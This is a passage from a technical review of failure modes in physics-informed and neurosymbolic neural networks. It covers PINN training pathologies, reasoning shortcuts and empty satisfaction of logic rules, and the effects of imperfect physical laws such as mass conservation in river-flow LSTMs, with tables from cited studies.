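*ProPINN* (2025) gives another explanation. Only the initial and boundary conditions specify the network's output values. Inside the region, the residual just relates the output's derivatives to one another. The correct values therefore have to spread inwards during training, and if they don't, the network can settle on a trivial solution.

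*Finite Volume-Informed Neural Network Framework for 2D Shallow Water Equations* (2026) describes a network that was meant to predict water flowing through a channel but settled on water that hardly moved. Still water satisfies the flow equations nearly everywhere. It violates the inlet condition, but that condition applied at only a few points, compared with roughly 100,000 collocation points in the interior. Adding known flow values inside the channel made the pull towards the right solution about 44 times as strong. Loss balancing addresses the same imbalance without extra data.

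Researchers have also tried moving the collocation points. R3, a method by Arka Daw and colleagues, keeps the points where the residual is high and redraws the others at random. But *LIGO-PINN* (2026) reports that resampling still fails on complex equations. It adds that gradual training becomes ambiguous when an equation has several coefficients, because there is no obvious order in which to raise them. An uneven residual is also a warning sign. According to *Curriculum Learning of Physics-Informed Neural Networks based on Spatial Correlation* (2026), a few very large values among many small ones can reveal a barrier that the correct values haven't crossed.

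Another remedy is to make predictions for overlapping stretches of time and penalise any disagreement between them, as the Mamba-based network in *Sub-Sequential Physics-Informed Learning with State Space Model* does. He and Yuan tested this network on convection with and without the penalty. With it, two of five runs succeeded in 32-bit arithmetic and three in 64-bit. Without it, every error was above 100%, so the improvement came from the penalty rather than the unusual architecture.

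### High frequencies

Neural networks tend to learn smooth, slowly varying patterns before rapid ones, a tendency called spectral bias. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) gives the usual explanation. We can split the error into separate patterns, each of which shrinks exponentially at its own rate $\mu$:

$$\text{error after training time } s \;=\; \text{initial error} \times e^{-\mu s}$$

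Suppose $\mu$ is 1 for a slow pattern and 0.001 for a fast one. When training has reduced the slow pattern's error to 1% of its initial size, 99.5% of the fast pattern's error remains. The loss curve may look flat by then, because the slow pattern has little error left and the fast pattern's error is falling very slowly.

Spectral bias probably contributes to the convection failure, since the wave passes eight times, which makes the solution oscillate rapidly in time. But it doesn't make the problem unsolvable, because plain networks solved it with 64-bit arithmetic or a slope penalty.

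Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, found a problem on which those improvements weren't enough. They simulated sound at 475 kHz in molten metal, where the wavelength is about 3 mm, and gave each network 136 values of the true solution as well as the equation. They tried five established designs:

- a plain PINN
- a Fourier-feature network, which receives sines and cosines of the coordinates as inputs
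- a SIREN, which uses sine waves as activation functions
- a finite-basis PINN, which divides the region among several small networks
- a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns its activation functions

All five failed on the median of five random starts, even with 64-bit arithmetic and an optimiser that makes better use of curvature, though individual starts occasionally did better. The researchers' own design, a network with a single layer of adjustable polynomials, had an error of about 1%.

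The experiment varied the design, size, precision and optimiser, but not the number of collocation points, and it didn't include a slope penalty. It therefore shows that higher precision and a better optimiser can be insufficient, but it doesn't rule out overfitting. The team that ran the experiment also created the winning design, and would naturally know best how to set it up.

The polynomial network needed 64-bit arithmetic to model the vibrations of a tuning fork. Its error on the second vibration pattern was 0.0001% in 64-bit and 140% in 32-bit. The equation contains a fourth derivative, and repeated differentiation magnifies rounding errors.

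Designs that reduce spectral bias have drawbacks. *PILIR* (2026) notes that choosing the frequencies for Fourier features takes a lot of trial and error. *A Systematic Benchmark of Physics-Informed Neural Network Architectures* (2026) compared networks on equations for charged particles in an electric field. In plain networks, the error for the rapidly varying electric potential was about ten times the error for the particle concentrations. Several specialised designs removed this gap, but they took longer to learn the slowly varying patterns, so none had the lowest total error after 100,000 rounds of training.

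### Accurate values with inaccurate derivatives

A network's values can be nearly right while its derivatives are badly wrong. If its output contains a small ripple $\varepsilon \sin(kx)$, the second derivative contains a ripple of size $\varepsilon k^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $k = 30$, an error invisible on a plot of the output produces an error of up to 0.9 in the second derivative.

Koyamada (2026), in *A derivative-fidelity failure mode in physics-informed neural networks*, measured this by training small networks on the values of $e^x$ between −2 and 2. This function equals its own second derivative, so errors in the two are on the same scale. With $\tanh$ activations, the root mean squared error was 0.013 for the values and 0.83 for the second derivative. The second-derivative errors were concentrated at the right-hand end, where the curve is steepest, and reached 6.2, close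 to the function's maximum of 7.4. Sine activations reduced the largest error to 3.9. Increasing the training points from 32 to 512 didn't reliably help.

Koyamada's networks were trained without a differential equation. A PINN's residual trains the derivatives directly, which seems to make them much more accurate. On an easy version of the Allen–Cahn equation, Morrow and colleagues' plain PINN had a relative error of 0.17% for the solution and at most 0.55% for its second derivatives. Inaccurate derivatives are a greater danger when measurements dominate the loss, or when a network is trained on data alone and its derivatives are then used to test or discover a physical law.

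### Diagnosing a run

The most useful test is to compute the residual at several thousand random points that training didn't use, and compare it with the residual at the collocation points. The initial and boundary errors should be checked in the same way, because an output of zero everywhere has a perfect residual. Musah's checks on identities can catch further errors that a residual misses. Repeating the run from several random starts also helps. On the wave equation, He and Yuan found that three of ten starts succeeded only in 32-bit arithmetic and five only in 64-bit, so a comparison from a single start could have favoured either precision.

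Where a conventional solver can handle the problem, or even a simplified version of it, comparing its solution with the network's is better still. Morrow and colleagues used a conventional solver to calculate the reference solution for one of their test equations in 0.1 seconds.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual low at the collocation points but high at fresh points | Overfitting to the collocation points | Plot the residual between neighbouring points and look for dips at the points themselves | More points or new ones during training, or a penalty on the residual's slope or on large weights |
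| Residual high at both sets of points, and the loss has stopped falling | Optimiser stopped early | Continue the same run in 64-bit arithmetic with a tighter stopping threshold | 64-bit arithmetic, or an optimiser that makes better use of curvature |
| Residual high at both sets of points, but only for large coefficients | Equation too hard to learn in one go | Solve the same equation with a smaller coefficient | Gradual training, or short time segments |
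| Output right at the start or edges and almost zero inside | Correct values haven't spread inwards | Map the output and the residual, and compare the sizes of the loss terms | Measurements inside the region, balanced loss terms, or more points where the residual is high |
| Broad shape right, rapid variations missing | Spectral bias | Compare the errors in slow and rapid patterns, using a case with a known solution | Fourier features, sine activations, smaller subregions or a polynomial network |
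| Values fit the measurements, but the residual is large in a few places | Inaccurate derivatives | Check the largest residual as well as the average, especially near edges and steep slopes | More weight on the residual, more collocation points in those places, or sine activations |

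## When a rule is satisfied for the wrong reason

A network trained on a logic rule can have a penalty near zero and still be wrong, as a PINN can. One such failure is empty satisfaction, where the network learns to predict that the "if" part of the rule is false, so the rule never applies. The other is a reasoning shortcut, where the network predicts the right labels from concepts that don't mean what their names suggest.

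### Denying the "if" part

"If A then B" is true whenever A is false. With the product operators of fuzzy logic, its truth value is $1 - a + ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the truth values of A and B. If a network returns $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.05$, the rule's truth value is 0.43. Raising $b$ increases it at a rate of $a = 0.6$, while lowering $a$ increases it at a rate of $1 - b = 0.95$, so training pushes $a$ down more strongly than it pushes $b$ up.

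The pull on B also weakens as $a$ falls. If gradient descent changed $a$ and $b$ directly in tiny steps, $a$ would reach zero when $b$ had risen only to 0.26. The rule would then be completely true, so $b$ would stop moving. The same happens from any starting point where $a + b$ is less than 1.

In a real network the imbalance can be even greater, because the network calculates a raw score for each statement and then converts it into a probability $p$. This conversion multiplies the slope by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for A but less than 0.05 for B, so the push on A's score is eight times as strong as the pull on B's.

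The Łukasiewicz fuzzy operator, $\min(1, 1 - a + b)$, lowers $a$ and raises $b$ equally, but *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) points out that its gradient vanishes as soon as A is no truer than B. A network that gives both statements a probability of 5% therefore learns nothing from the rule. A formula that can only raise $b$ avoids teaching the network to deny A, but the one in the 2020 operator tests made the network less accurate than having no rule.

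Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured empty satisfaction in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They trained a network without labels for sixes, using the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. Takemura and Inoue later repeated the test. In the table, "Denied" is the share of test sixes that the network did not call a 9 when they were turned upside down.

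| Method | Denied, Li | Sixes recognised, Li | Denied, Takemura and Inoue | Sixes recognised, Takemura and Inoue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 27.4% | 0% | 33.0% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 78.0% | 0% | 93.7% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 49.7% | 97.7% | 96.9% | 0% |

The method in the last row gives the two parts of the rule separate weights that add up to 1. It learns these weights during training, so different images can satisfy the rule in different ways. This worked very well in the original study but not at all in the repeat, which used 10,000 examples and five passes through them. The method may need longer training, or it may depend on details of the set-up.

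The matrix method, Takemura and Inoue's 2026 remedy, recognised most of the sixes. But when they removed the labels for nines instead and reversed the rule, it recognised 65.6% of the nines, compared with 96.2% for DeepStochLog. On a different collection of handwritten digits, the matrix method recognised 42.4% of the sixes and DeepStochLog recognised 56.6%.

Takemura and Inoue attribute the result to the direct link between each network output and one statement in the rule. This link can't be the whole explanation, because NeurASP, another logic system, also has it but recognised no sixes. For this rule, the matrix penalty depends only on $a - b$, so its gradients with respect to $a$ and $b$ have equal magnitude, which may also help.

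*Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a check for empty satisfaction, in which a network satisfies the rule "if A, then B" by denying A. Suppose a network denies A for 950 of 1,000 images, and 20 of the other 50 satisfy the rule. The overall satisfaction rate is 97%, but the coverage, which is the share of images that actually test the rule, is only 5%, and the satisfaction rate among those images is 40%. A rough estimate of the expected coverage helps in interpreting the result. If A is "the image is a six" and a tenth of the images are sixes, a coverage near zero means that the network is denying A even when it is true.

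### Right labels from wrong concepts

Suppose a network has to read two handwritten digits, but the training labels give only their sum. The training data contain two pairs, an image of 4 and 5 labelled 9, and an image of 3 and 2 labelled 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 ways of assigning digits to the four shapes satisfy both labels, and 59 of them are wrong. For example, the network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. Even if each shape must stand for a different digit, 36 assignments still fit.

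Marconato and colleagues give a more worrying example from driving. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still stops at the right times, because either one requires stopping. More images of the same kind don't correct the confusion, even if they show every combination of lights and pedestrians.

The confusion becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose the same network is used in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on in an emergency when there are people in the road.

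Such errors are common in tests. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured how accurately models identified concepts on rsbench, a set of tasks designed to expose reasoning shortcuts. One task, MNIST-EvenOdd, involves adding digits but includes only some digit combinations. Semantic loss and DeepProbLog each identified 8% of the digits correctly, Logic Tensor Networks identified 13%, and CCN+, which builds the rule into its output layer, identified 3%. Random guessing would get about 10%.

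Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts do no harm when the data resemble the training data and the user needs only accurate labels that obey the rule. Under the original rule, the driving network with mixed-up concepts is as safe as a correct one, and correcting its concepts would cost money for no benefit. This reasoning doesn't apply to empty satisfaction, because there the network gets the sixes themselves wrong.

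Satisfying a rule with the wrong concepts also causes problems when people rely on those concepts. If the car stops for a pedestrian and reports a red light, its explanation is false. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would not show that it stops for real ones if "pedestrian" meant something else inside the network. Further training can also spread the error, since a network that later learns about stop signs may confuse them with its faulty concept of a red light.

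### Four causes and a way to count

Let $g$ be the true concepts in an input, and let $\beta(g)$ be the label that the rule assigns to them. A network may read $g$ as some other set of concepts, $\alpha(g)$. Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts by going through every reading $\alpha$ that the network could learn:

$$\text{shortcuts} = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big] - 1$$

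The bracket counts as 1 if the reading gives the right label every time and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 removes the correct reading. Four things affect the count:

- **The rule.** With two yes-or-no concepts, the label $2c_1 + c_2$ has a different value for each of the four combinations, so it allows no shortcuts. The label "$c_1$ or $c_2$" has the same value for three of them.
- **The coverage of the data.** In the addition example, a new pair, 5 + 5 = 10, fixes the reading of 5 and therefore of 4, which leaves six assignments. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct one.
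- **The objective.** A second network can try to redraw the image from the concepts, with a penalty for a poor copy. This rules out reading both 2 and 5 as 4, but not swapping two digits, since the second network can learn the same swap.
- **The network's freedom.** Suppose the label records whether two binary digits differ. A network that reads both images together has 15 shortcuts. If it must read each image separately and in the same way, only one remains, the swap of 0 and 1, which gets every label right and every digit wrong.

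The number of readings that fit every label grows very quickly. A simplified driving task has three concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. One of the eight combinations means "go", and the other seven mean "stop". An unrestricted network can read each "stop" combination as any of the seven and still fit every label, which gives $7^7 = 823{,}543$ readings.

If the count is zero, a network that predicts the labels perfectly must have the right concepts. The proof assumes that the rule is correct, that the input shows the concepts unambiguously, and that each combination of concepts has one label. It also assumes that the network can't gain by splitting its probability between concepts that lead to different labels, which holds for semantic loss and DeepProbLog.

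Another 2023 result, by Kaifu Wang, Efthymia Tsamoura and Dan Roth, covers networks that read each item separately and in the same way. Its main condition is that repeating a concept gives a different label for each concept. Sums meet this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 all differ. A small label error then implies a small concept error if the data cover the pairs well. For two digits, the bound on the concept error shrinks as the square root of the label error, so cutting the label error by a factor of 100 cuts the bound by only a factor of 10.

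Semantic loss, fuzzy logic and probabilistic logic agree on whether a rule is satisfied when every concept is definitely true or false, so they share any shortcut that gives every concept a definite value. Switching between these methods doesn't remove those shortcuts, but it can change which solution training finds.

Takemura and Inoue tested this with digits from 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three ways of reading the images as digits satisfy all four sums, and no method identified more than about 41% of the digits correctly. Adding 0 + 2 leaves only the correct reading. NeurASP then rose to 97.4% and the matrix method to 68.3%, while Logic Tensor Networks and semantic loss stayed at 19.1%, about what a network gets by calling every image the same digit. Ruling out every wrong reading therefore doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. DeepProbLog scored 0.2%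 throughout, so far below guessing that the set-up may have been at fault.

### Checking and repairing the rules

A logic solver can count shortcuts without a trained network. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) used one to search for every reading of a network's outputs that satisfies a set of rules. If the solver finds a wrong reading, a repair program adds a statement that fixes the meaning of one output. The process repeats until only the intended reading is left.

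Checking only whether two concepts can be swapped can miss wrong assignments that move three or more concepts at once. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy the rules just as (0, 1, 2) does.

Proving that no shortcut exists is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set of rules. On the rsbench tasks, however, the search took about half a second or less, though it stopped at 10,000 readings.

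| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each concept is used once | Pins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two binary digits differ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition, digits 0 to 4, four sums | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapes and colours (Kandinsky, simplified) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Driving, real images (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
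| Driving, synthetic images (SDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

The repair works well for arithmetic, where one or two pins are enough. On BDD-OIA it required pinning all 21 outputs, so the rules did nothing to identify the concepts. Takemura and colleagues used only a few artificial examples for each of the last three tasks, and a full dataset would probably exclude some of the shortcuts. Pinning a network output to a concept such as "pedestrian" also usually requires labelled examples of pedestrians.

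Sometimes a new rule can keep a network from confusing two concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the rule that red and green lights are never on together. A network that reads pedestrians as red lights would break this rule whenever a pedestrian appeared beside a green light. But addition has no similar rule to add, since any change would make it a different operation.

### Comparing the remedies

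Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The scores below are F1 for the digits, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed and false detections. "Even use" means a term that rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often.

| Remedy | Concept labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
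| Redrawing the image | None | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Even use | None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Concept labels | Every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Even use and concept labels | Every 4 and 9 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | Every 4 and 9 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | One image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Prototypes were the only remedy that worked for all three systems, and they needed just ten labelled images. The network turns each image into a vector, and a concept's prototype is the average vector of its labelled examples. The probability of a concept $c$ depends on the distance from the image's vector $z$ to the prototype $m_c$:

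$$p(c) = \frac{e^{-\|z - m_c\|^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\|z - m_{c'}\|^2}}$$

If the squared distances to two prototypes are 1 and 3, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The rule still moves the vectors of unlabelled images during training, but it pulls them mainly towards prototypes that are already close. An image of a six that looks like the labelled six is therefore unlikely to be classified as a four just because the sum would fit.

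Part of the gain comes from having labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also trained ordinary networks on the same labelled images and more than 150 altered copies before applying the rule. On MNIST-EvenOdd, this raised concept accuracy to 51% to 64% for the three systems, compared with 95% to 98% for prototypes. On a task with coloured shapes, the two approaches were nearly equal, at 90% to 92% and 91% to 94%. Prototypes also need examples of nearly every concept. With DeepProbLog on the coloured shapes, the F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

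The results on real driving images are much weaker. With 126 labelled images from BDD-OIA, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 score from 0.08 to 0.16, but the scores varied by about 0.14 between runs, so the improvement is uncertain. However, the network merged fewer concepts into one. In a related test, an ordinary network with the same labels got worse at recognising concepts as the researchers added images without concept labels. In the survey by Marconato and colleagues, no remedy, not even full concept labels, had eliminated shortcuts on this dataset.

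Extra tasks require more labels, but not concept labels. In the example with 60 assignments, only 15 still fit if the network must also predict whether the first digit is larger than the second, and only four fit if it must predict the product instead. Marconato and colleagues say that the sum and the product leave only the correct assignment, but exchanging the two digits in a pair changes neither the sum nor the product. All three tasks together leave only the correct assignment. Extra tasks have worked in arithmetic, but researchers have yet to test them on driving.

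Another approach is to accept that shortcuts exist and find out which concepts they affect. Several networks trained on the same labels may learn different shortcuts. If one classifies a figure in the road as a pedestrian and another classifies it as a red light, their average gives each concept a probability of about 0.5, which suggests that neither classification is reliable. The bears method, published in 2024, uses such a group of networks. It needs no concept labels, but it takes several times as much training as a single network and doesn't correct the concepts. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence that a concept is reliable than disagreement is that it's unreliable, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

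Disagreement also shows which labels are worth collecting. Takemura and colleagues give an example with four symbols that stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once. The first and fourth add up to 3, and so do the second and third. This leaves eight possible readings. Learning that the first symbol is 0 reduces these to two, and learning that the second is 1 leaves only the correct one. In less favourable cases, someone has to label every symbol on which the readings disagree.

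## When the knowledge is wrong, incomplete or does not match the measurements

Even a network with the right concepts will make mistakes if the rule is wrong. Scientists often know only part of what governs a system. Lake simulators, for example, represent heat and water well enough, but Karpatne and colleagues point out that researchers understand oxygen, organic matter and plankton much less well and model them with approximate equations that have many adjustable constants. Knowledge is misspecified if it is false or incomplete, or if it describes quantities other than those measured. Misspecified knowledge can still improve a network's predictions, especially when there are few data.

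### How a false law can help

Suppose the true value of a quantity is 3, a law gives 2, and each measurement has a random error with a variance of 4. The average of $n$ measurements has an expected squared error of $4/n$. If we instead take the midpoint between that average and the law's value, we halve both errors, which divides their squares by four:

$$\frac{1}{4}\times 1^2 + \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{4}{n} = 0.25 + \frac{1}{n}$$

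| Measurements | Data alone | Midpoint | Best possible mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.038 |

With fewer than 12 measurements, the midpoint is more accurate than the data alone, even though the law is false. With more than 12, it is less accurate, because more data does not reduce the 0.25 that comes from the law.

The midpoint corresponds to a penalty with $\lambda = 1$, when the data loss is the average squared distance from the measurements. The best mixture has $\lambda = 4/n$, which is the variance of one measurement divided by the product of $n$ and the law's squared error. This best $\lambda$ falls from 1 with four measurements to 0.04 with 100, so a weight tuned on a small dataset is too large for a big one. This is why Doumèche and colleagues' estimate with $\lambda$ proportional to $1/n$ did well with an imperfect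 heat equation.

In 2022, Jianyi Yang and Shaolei Ren proved a related upper bound on the expected error of very wide networks. The bound depends on the flaws in both the labels and the knowledge, and the weight controls the trade-off between them. In their analysis, knowledge counteracts noisy labels and supplements the labels where there are too few.

These two uses may need different weights. At an input with 100 measurements, the best weight in our example is $\lambda = 0.04$. At an input with no measurements, the law's value of 2 may be the only information available, and its squared error of 1 may be much smaller than the network's error without the law.

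### River flow and the conservation of mass

In a river basin, the area that drains to one point on a river, the change in stored water equals the water that enters minus the water that leaves. Nobody doubts this law, but hydrologists have been arguing about it because rainfall records contain errors and some of the water evaporates or seeps deep underground without anyone measuring it.

The standard network for predicting river flow from the weather is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It reads the weather record day by day and keeps a set of numbers, called cells, as its memory. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, designed a version whose cells are stores of water. On each day it calculates

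$$m = R\,c + i\,x, \qquad h = o \odot m, \qquad c_{\text{new}} = (1 - o) \odot m$$

Here $c$ is the water in each store, $x$ is the day's rain, and $i$ is the share of the rain that goes to each store. The matrix $R$ moves water between stores, $o$ is the fraction of each store that flows out as $h$, and $\odot$ means multiplication store by store. The shares in $i$ add up to 1, and so does each column of $R$, so the total amount of water never changes. The network learns how $i$, $R$ and $o$ depend on the weather, the basin and the contents of the stores.

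For example, if two stores hold 6 and 4 mm of water and $R$ moves half of the first store's water into the second, they then hold 3 and 7 mm. Adding 10 mm of rain, split into 8 and 2 mm, raises them to 11 and 9 mm. If a fifth of the water in the first store then flows out, 2.2 mm leaves and 8.8 and 9 mm remain. The outflow and the remaining water total 20 mm, which equals the initial 10 mm plus the rain.

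Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Architecture for Conservative Dynamical Systems*, suggested excluding some of the network's outflows from the predicted river flow, so that they can represent unobserved losses through evaporation and seepage. This lets the network discard surplus water but not add water that is missing from the record. If the record shows 900 mm of rain a year and the river carries 950 mm, perhaps because a spring brings in water from outside the basin, the network can't match the flow for long.

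Hoedt and colleagues trained ten networks of each kind on ten years of data from 447 basins in the United States and combined their predictions. The table gives the median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average flow. The last column gives the median error in the highest 2% of flows.

| Model | NSE | Error in peak flows |
|---|---|---|
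| LSTM | 0.763 | −15.7% |
| LSTM that conserves mass | 0.744 | −14.7% |
| HBV, the best conventional model | 0.676 | −18.5% |

Conserving mass made the predictions slightly worse overall but slightly better for floods. The improvement for floods was statistically significant, but both networks still underestimated the peaks by about 15%. The stores are also easier to interpret than ordinary cells. In one basin, the sum of several stores closely followed the snow cover calculated by an established snow model, although the network was given no snow data.

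### Does strict conservation cost accuracy?

In 2020, the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that neural networks might outperform conventional models because they don't have to make inaccurate measurements of rainfall and river flow balance. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 531 US basins with two rainfall records, Daymet and NLDAS. The records disagree about long-term totals, particularly in the eastern half of the country, so at least one must be wrong.

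The researchers trained both kinds of network on all the basins together, using nine years of data, and tested them on ten earlier years. They compared the networks with SAC-SMA, a conventional model that also conserves mass, and fitted its constants to each basin separately. The Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) compares the predicted and measured flow by their correlation, average and variability, and a perfect score is again 1. Mutual information measures how much information the predictions contain about the measured flow, even if they are consistently too high or too low.

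| Rainfall record | Model | Median NSE | Median KGE | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | LSTM | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Daymet | LSTM that conserves mass | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Daymet | SAC-SMA | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| NLDAS | LSTM | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| NLDAS | LSTM that conserves mass | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| NLDAS | SAC-SMA | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

With Daymet, the ordinary LSTM had the higher KGE in 323 basins and the mass-conserving LSTM in 208. With NLDAS, the mass-conserving LSTM had the higher KGE in 282 basins and the ordinary LSTM in 249.

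Frame and colleagues concluded that strict conservation generally harms predictions but explains only a small part of the networks' advantage over conventional models. The median NSE and KGE are better evidence that the effect is small than that it is harmful, because the networks with and without strict conservation differ by at most 0.01, which is within the margin of error. Mutual information falls more consistently under strict conservation, by about two-fifths of the gap between the LSTM and SAC-SMA. Some of that decline may come from how the network handles unobserved water rather than from conservation itself, so the researchers treat the difference between the networks as an upper limit on the harm.

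SAC-SMA predicted far too much river flow in the east with Daymet but not with NLDAS, so Daymet probably overstates the rainfall there. Yet both networks did better with Daymet than with NLDAS. A network can learn to correct a bias that follows a pattern, and the mass-conserving network could do so by sending the surplus to its unobserved outflows. SAC-SMA also conserves mass, so its fixed formulas for how water moves through a basin are a more likely cause of its poor results than conservation. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza et al., 2026) likewise describes traditional hydrological models as easy to interpret but often limited by their rigidity and assumptions.

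A later study, *Robustness of the long short-term memory network in rainfall-runoff prediction* (Li and Zhao, 2024), found a clearer benefit from conservation. It used Daymet data and trained a separate network for each of the 531 basins. The table gives the median KGE, averaged over ten random starts.

| Years of training data | LSTM | LSTM that conserves mass | Basins where conservation helped significantly |
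|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.493 | 0.580 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.649 | 0.660 | 37% |

With three years of data, conserving mass also halved the typical spread between random starts, from 0.073 to 0.036.

The two studies are compatible, because the law can add more to a network trained on three years of data from one river than to the networks of Frame and colleagues, which learned from almost 4,800 years of records across all the basins. Those networks reached a KGE of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the best single-basin network trained on nine years. The studies used different test periods and combined their networks differently, but data from other rivers seem to have helped much more than the law did.

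### Deliberately corrupted knowledge

In an experiment, researchers can choose how wrong the knowledge is, as Claes and colleagues did in 2026 with their penalty on a network's average response. In an artificial problem, the true effect of two inputs, both between 0 and 1, was $10\sin(\pi x_0 x_1)$. This curve completes half a cycle over that range, but the penalty used a sum of waves that complete one, two or three full cycles.

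The penalty still reduced the error with 300, 150 and 50 training examples. With 50, the wrong formula did better than the right one with unknown constants, apparently because the network didn't have to estimate the wave's frequency. However, this was a mild test, because a suitable mixture of the wrong waves stays within about 9% of the true curve's height.

In the concrete experiment, which was a harsher test, the square root of age helped almost as much as the logarithm on samples older than the training data. This is surprising because the two formulas diverge widely. If both match the strength at day 1 and at day 15, the age limit for training, the logarithm predicts that strength will rise 1.2 times as much between day 15 and day 365 as it did between day 1 and day 15, while the square root predicts 5.3 times as much. The penalty was soft and its constants were adjustable, so the network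 didn't have to follow the square root that far. The reported error is also an average over all the older samples and could hide larger errors for the oldest.

The landmarks of Dai and colleagues nearly always helped even when corrupted, but some kinds of corruption did more damage than others. Deleting half of the landmarks at random raised the error by 14% on average compared with intact landmarks. The largest shifts to the input regions raised it by 5%, and the largest shifts to the output ranges raised it by 19%.

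The shifts in the output ranges were independent and averaged zero, so they partly cancelled where landmarks overlapped. If ten landmarks have independent errors of about 1 and equal weights, the error of their average is about 0.3. But if an expert overestimates all ten by 1, the average is also too high by 1.

### Checking a law before training

A quick check before training is to put the measurements into the law and look at the residuals. In the example with a true value of 3, the average of 100 measurements has a standard error of 0.2, so it will typically be about five standard errors from the law's value of 2. With four measurements, the standard error is 1, and a gap of 1 could easily be due to chance.

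With only four measurements, failing to detect the false law does little harm because the law improves the estimate. At 12 measurements, the expected gap between the law and the data is 1.7 standard errors, and the midpoint between them becomes less accurate than the data alone. A test with the common threshold of two standard errors therefore detects the false law at roughly the point where giving it equal weight starts to hurt.

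Differential equations need more care, because estimating a derivative from readings magnifies their noise. Suppose we want to check $u' = -u$ with readings taken every 0.1 seconds, each with an error of about 0.01. The difference between two neighbouring readings has an error of about 0.014, and dividing by 0.1 to get the slope raises this to 0.14. It is better to add up both sides of the equation over a longer period:

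$$u(1) - u(0) = -\int_0^1 u\,dt$$

The left side now has an error of only 0.014, and the integral averages out much of the noise on the right.

A failed check doesn't show whether the law or the instrument is wrong. A second instrument can help, as the two rainfall records did. For a river, the check should cover several years, because water stored as snow or groundwater can carry over from one year to the next.

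Passing the check is only weak evidence that predictions outside the range of the data will be accurate. The square root and the logarithm have similar shapes at low ages, so a few noisy measurements of young concrete would hardly distinguish between them.

### Learning a correction

If the law is incomplete but not useless, a network can learn the missing part. In APHYNITY, a method that Yuan Yin and colleagues published in 2021, the prediction is the sum of a known formula and a network:

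$$\hat y = h_{\text{known}}(x;\, \phi) + h_{\text{network}}(x)$$

Training fits both the constants $\phi$ and the network to the data while keeping the network's contribution as small as possible. For a pendulum, the formula might include gravity while the network learns friction.

Without the limit on the network's contribution, the constants would be arbitrary. Suppose the truth is $y = 2x + 0.5x^2$ and the known formula is $\phi x$. The value $\phi = 2$ fits perfectly if the network learns $0.5x^2$, but $\phi = 0$ also fits if the network learns the whole function. Choosing the smallest correction gives a single value of $\phi$, but not necessarily the true one. For $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correction has the smallest average square at $\phi = 2.375$, because a steeper line fits part of the curve. The predictions are right, but the constant is 19% too high. Anyone who interprets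 $\phi$ as a physical constant should therefore check whether the missing part resembles the known one.

Claes and colleagues found that APHYNITY did better than their own penalty on an artificial problem in which the known effect was added to the others. When the known effect multiplied that of another input, APHYNITY was only slightly better than an ordinary network. On concrete older than the training samples, it was no better than an ordinary network, even though its formula included the logarithm. Nothing restrained the network's part of the sum at ages without data, so that part could cancel the effect of the logarithm. An earlier method by Claes and colleagues, which fits the formula first and then trains the network on what is left over, did much better on the older concrete.

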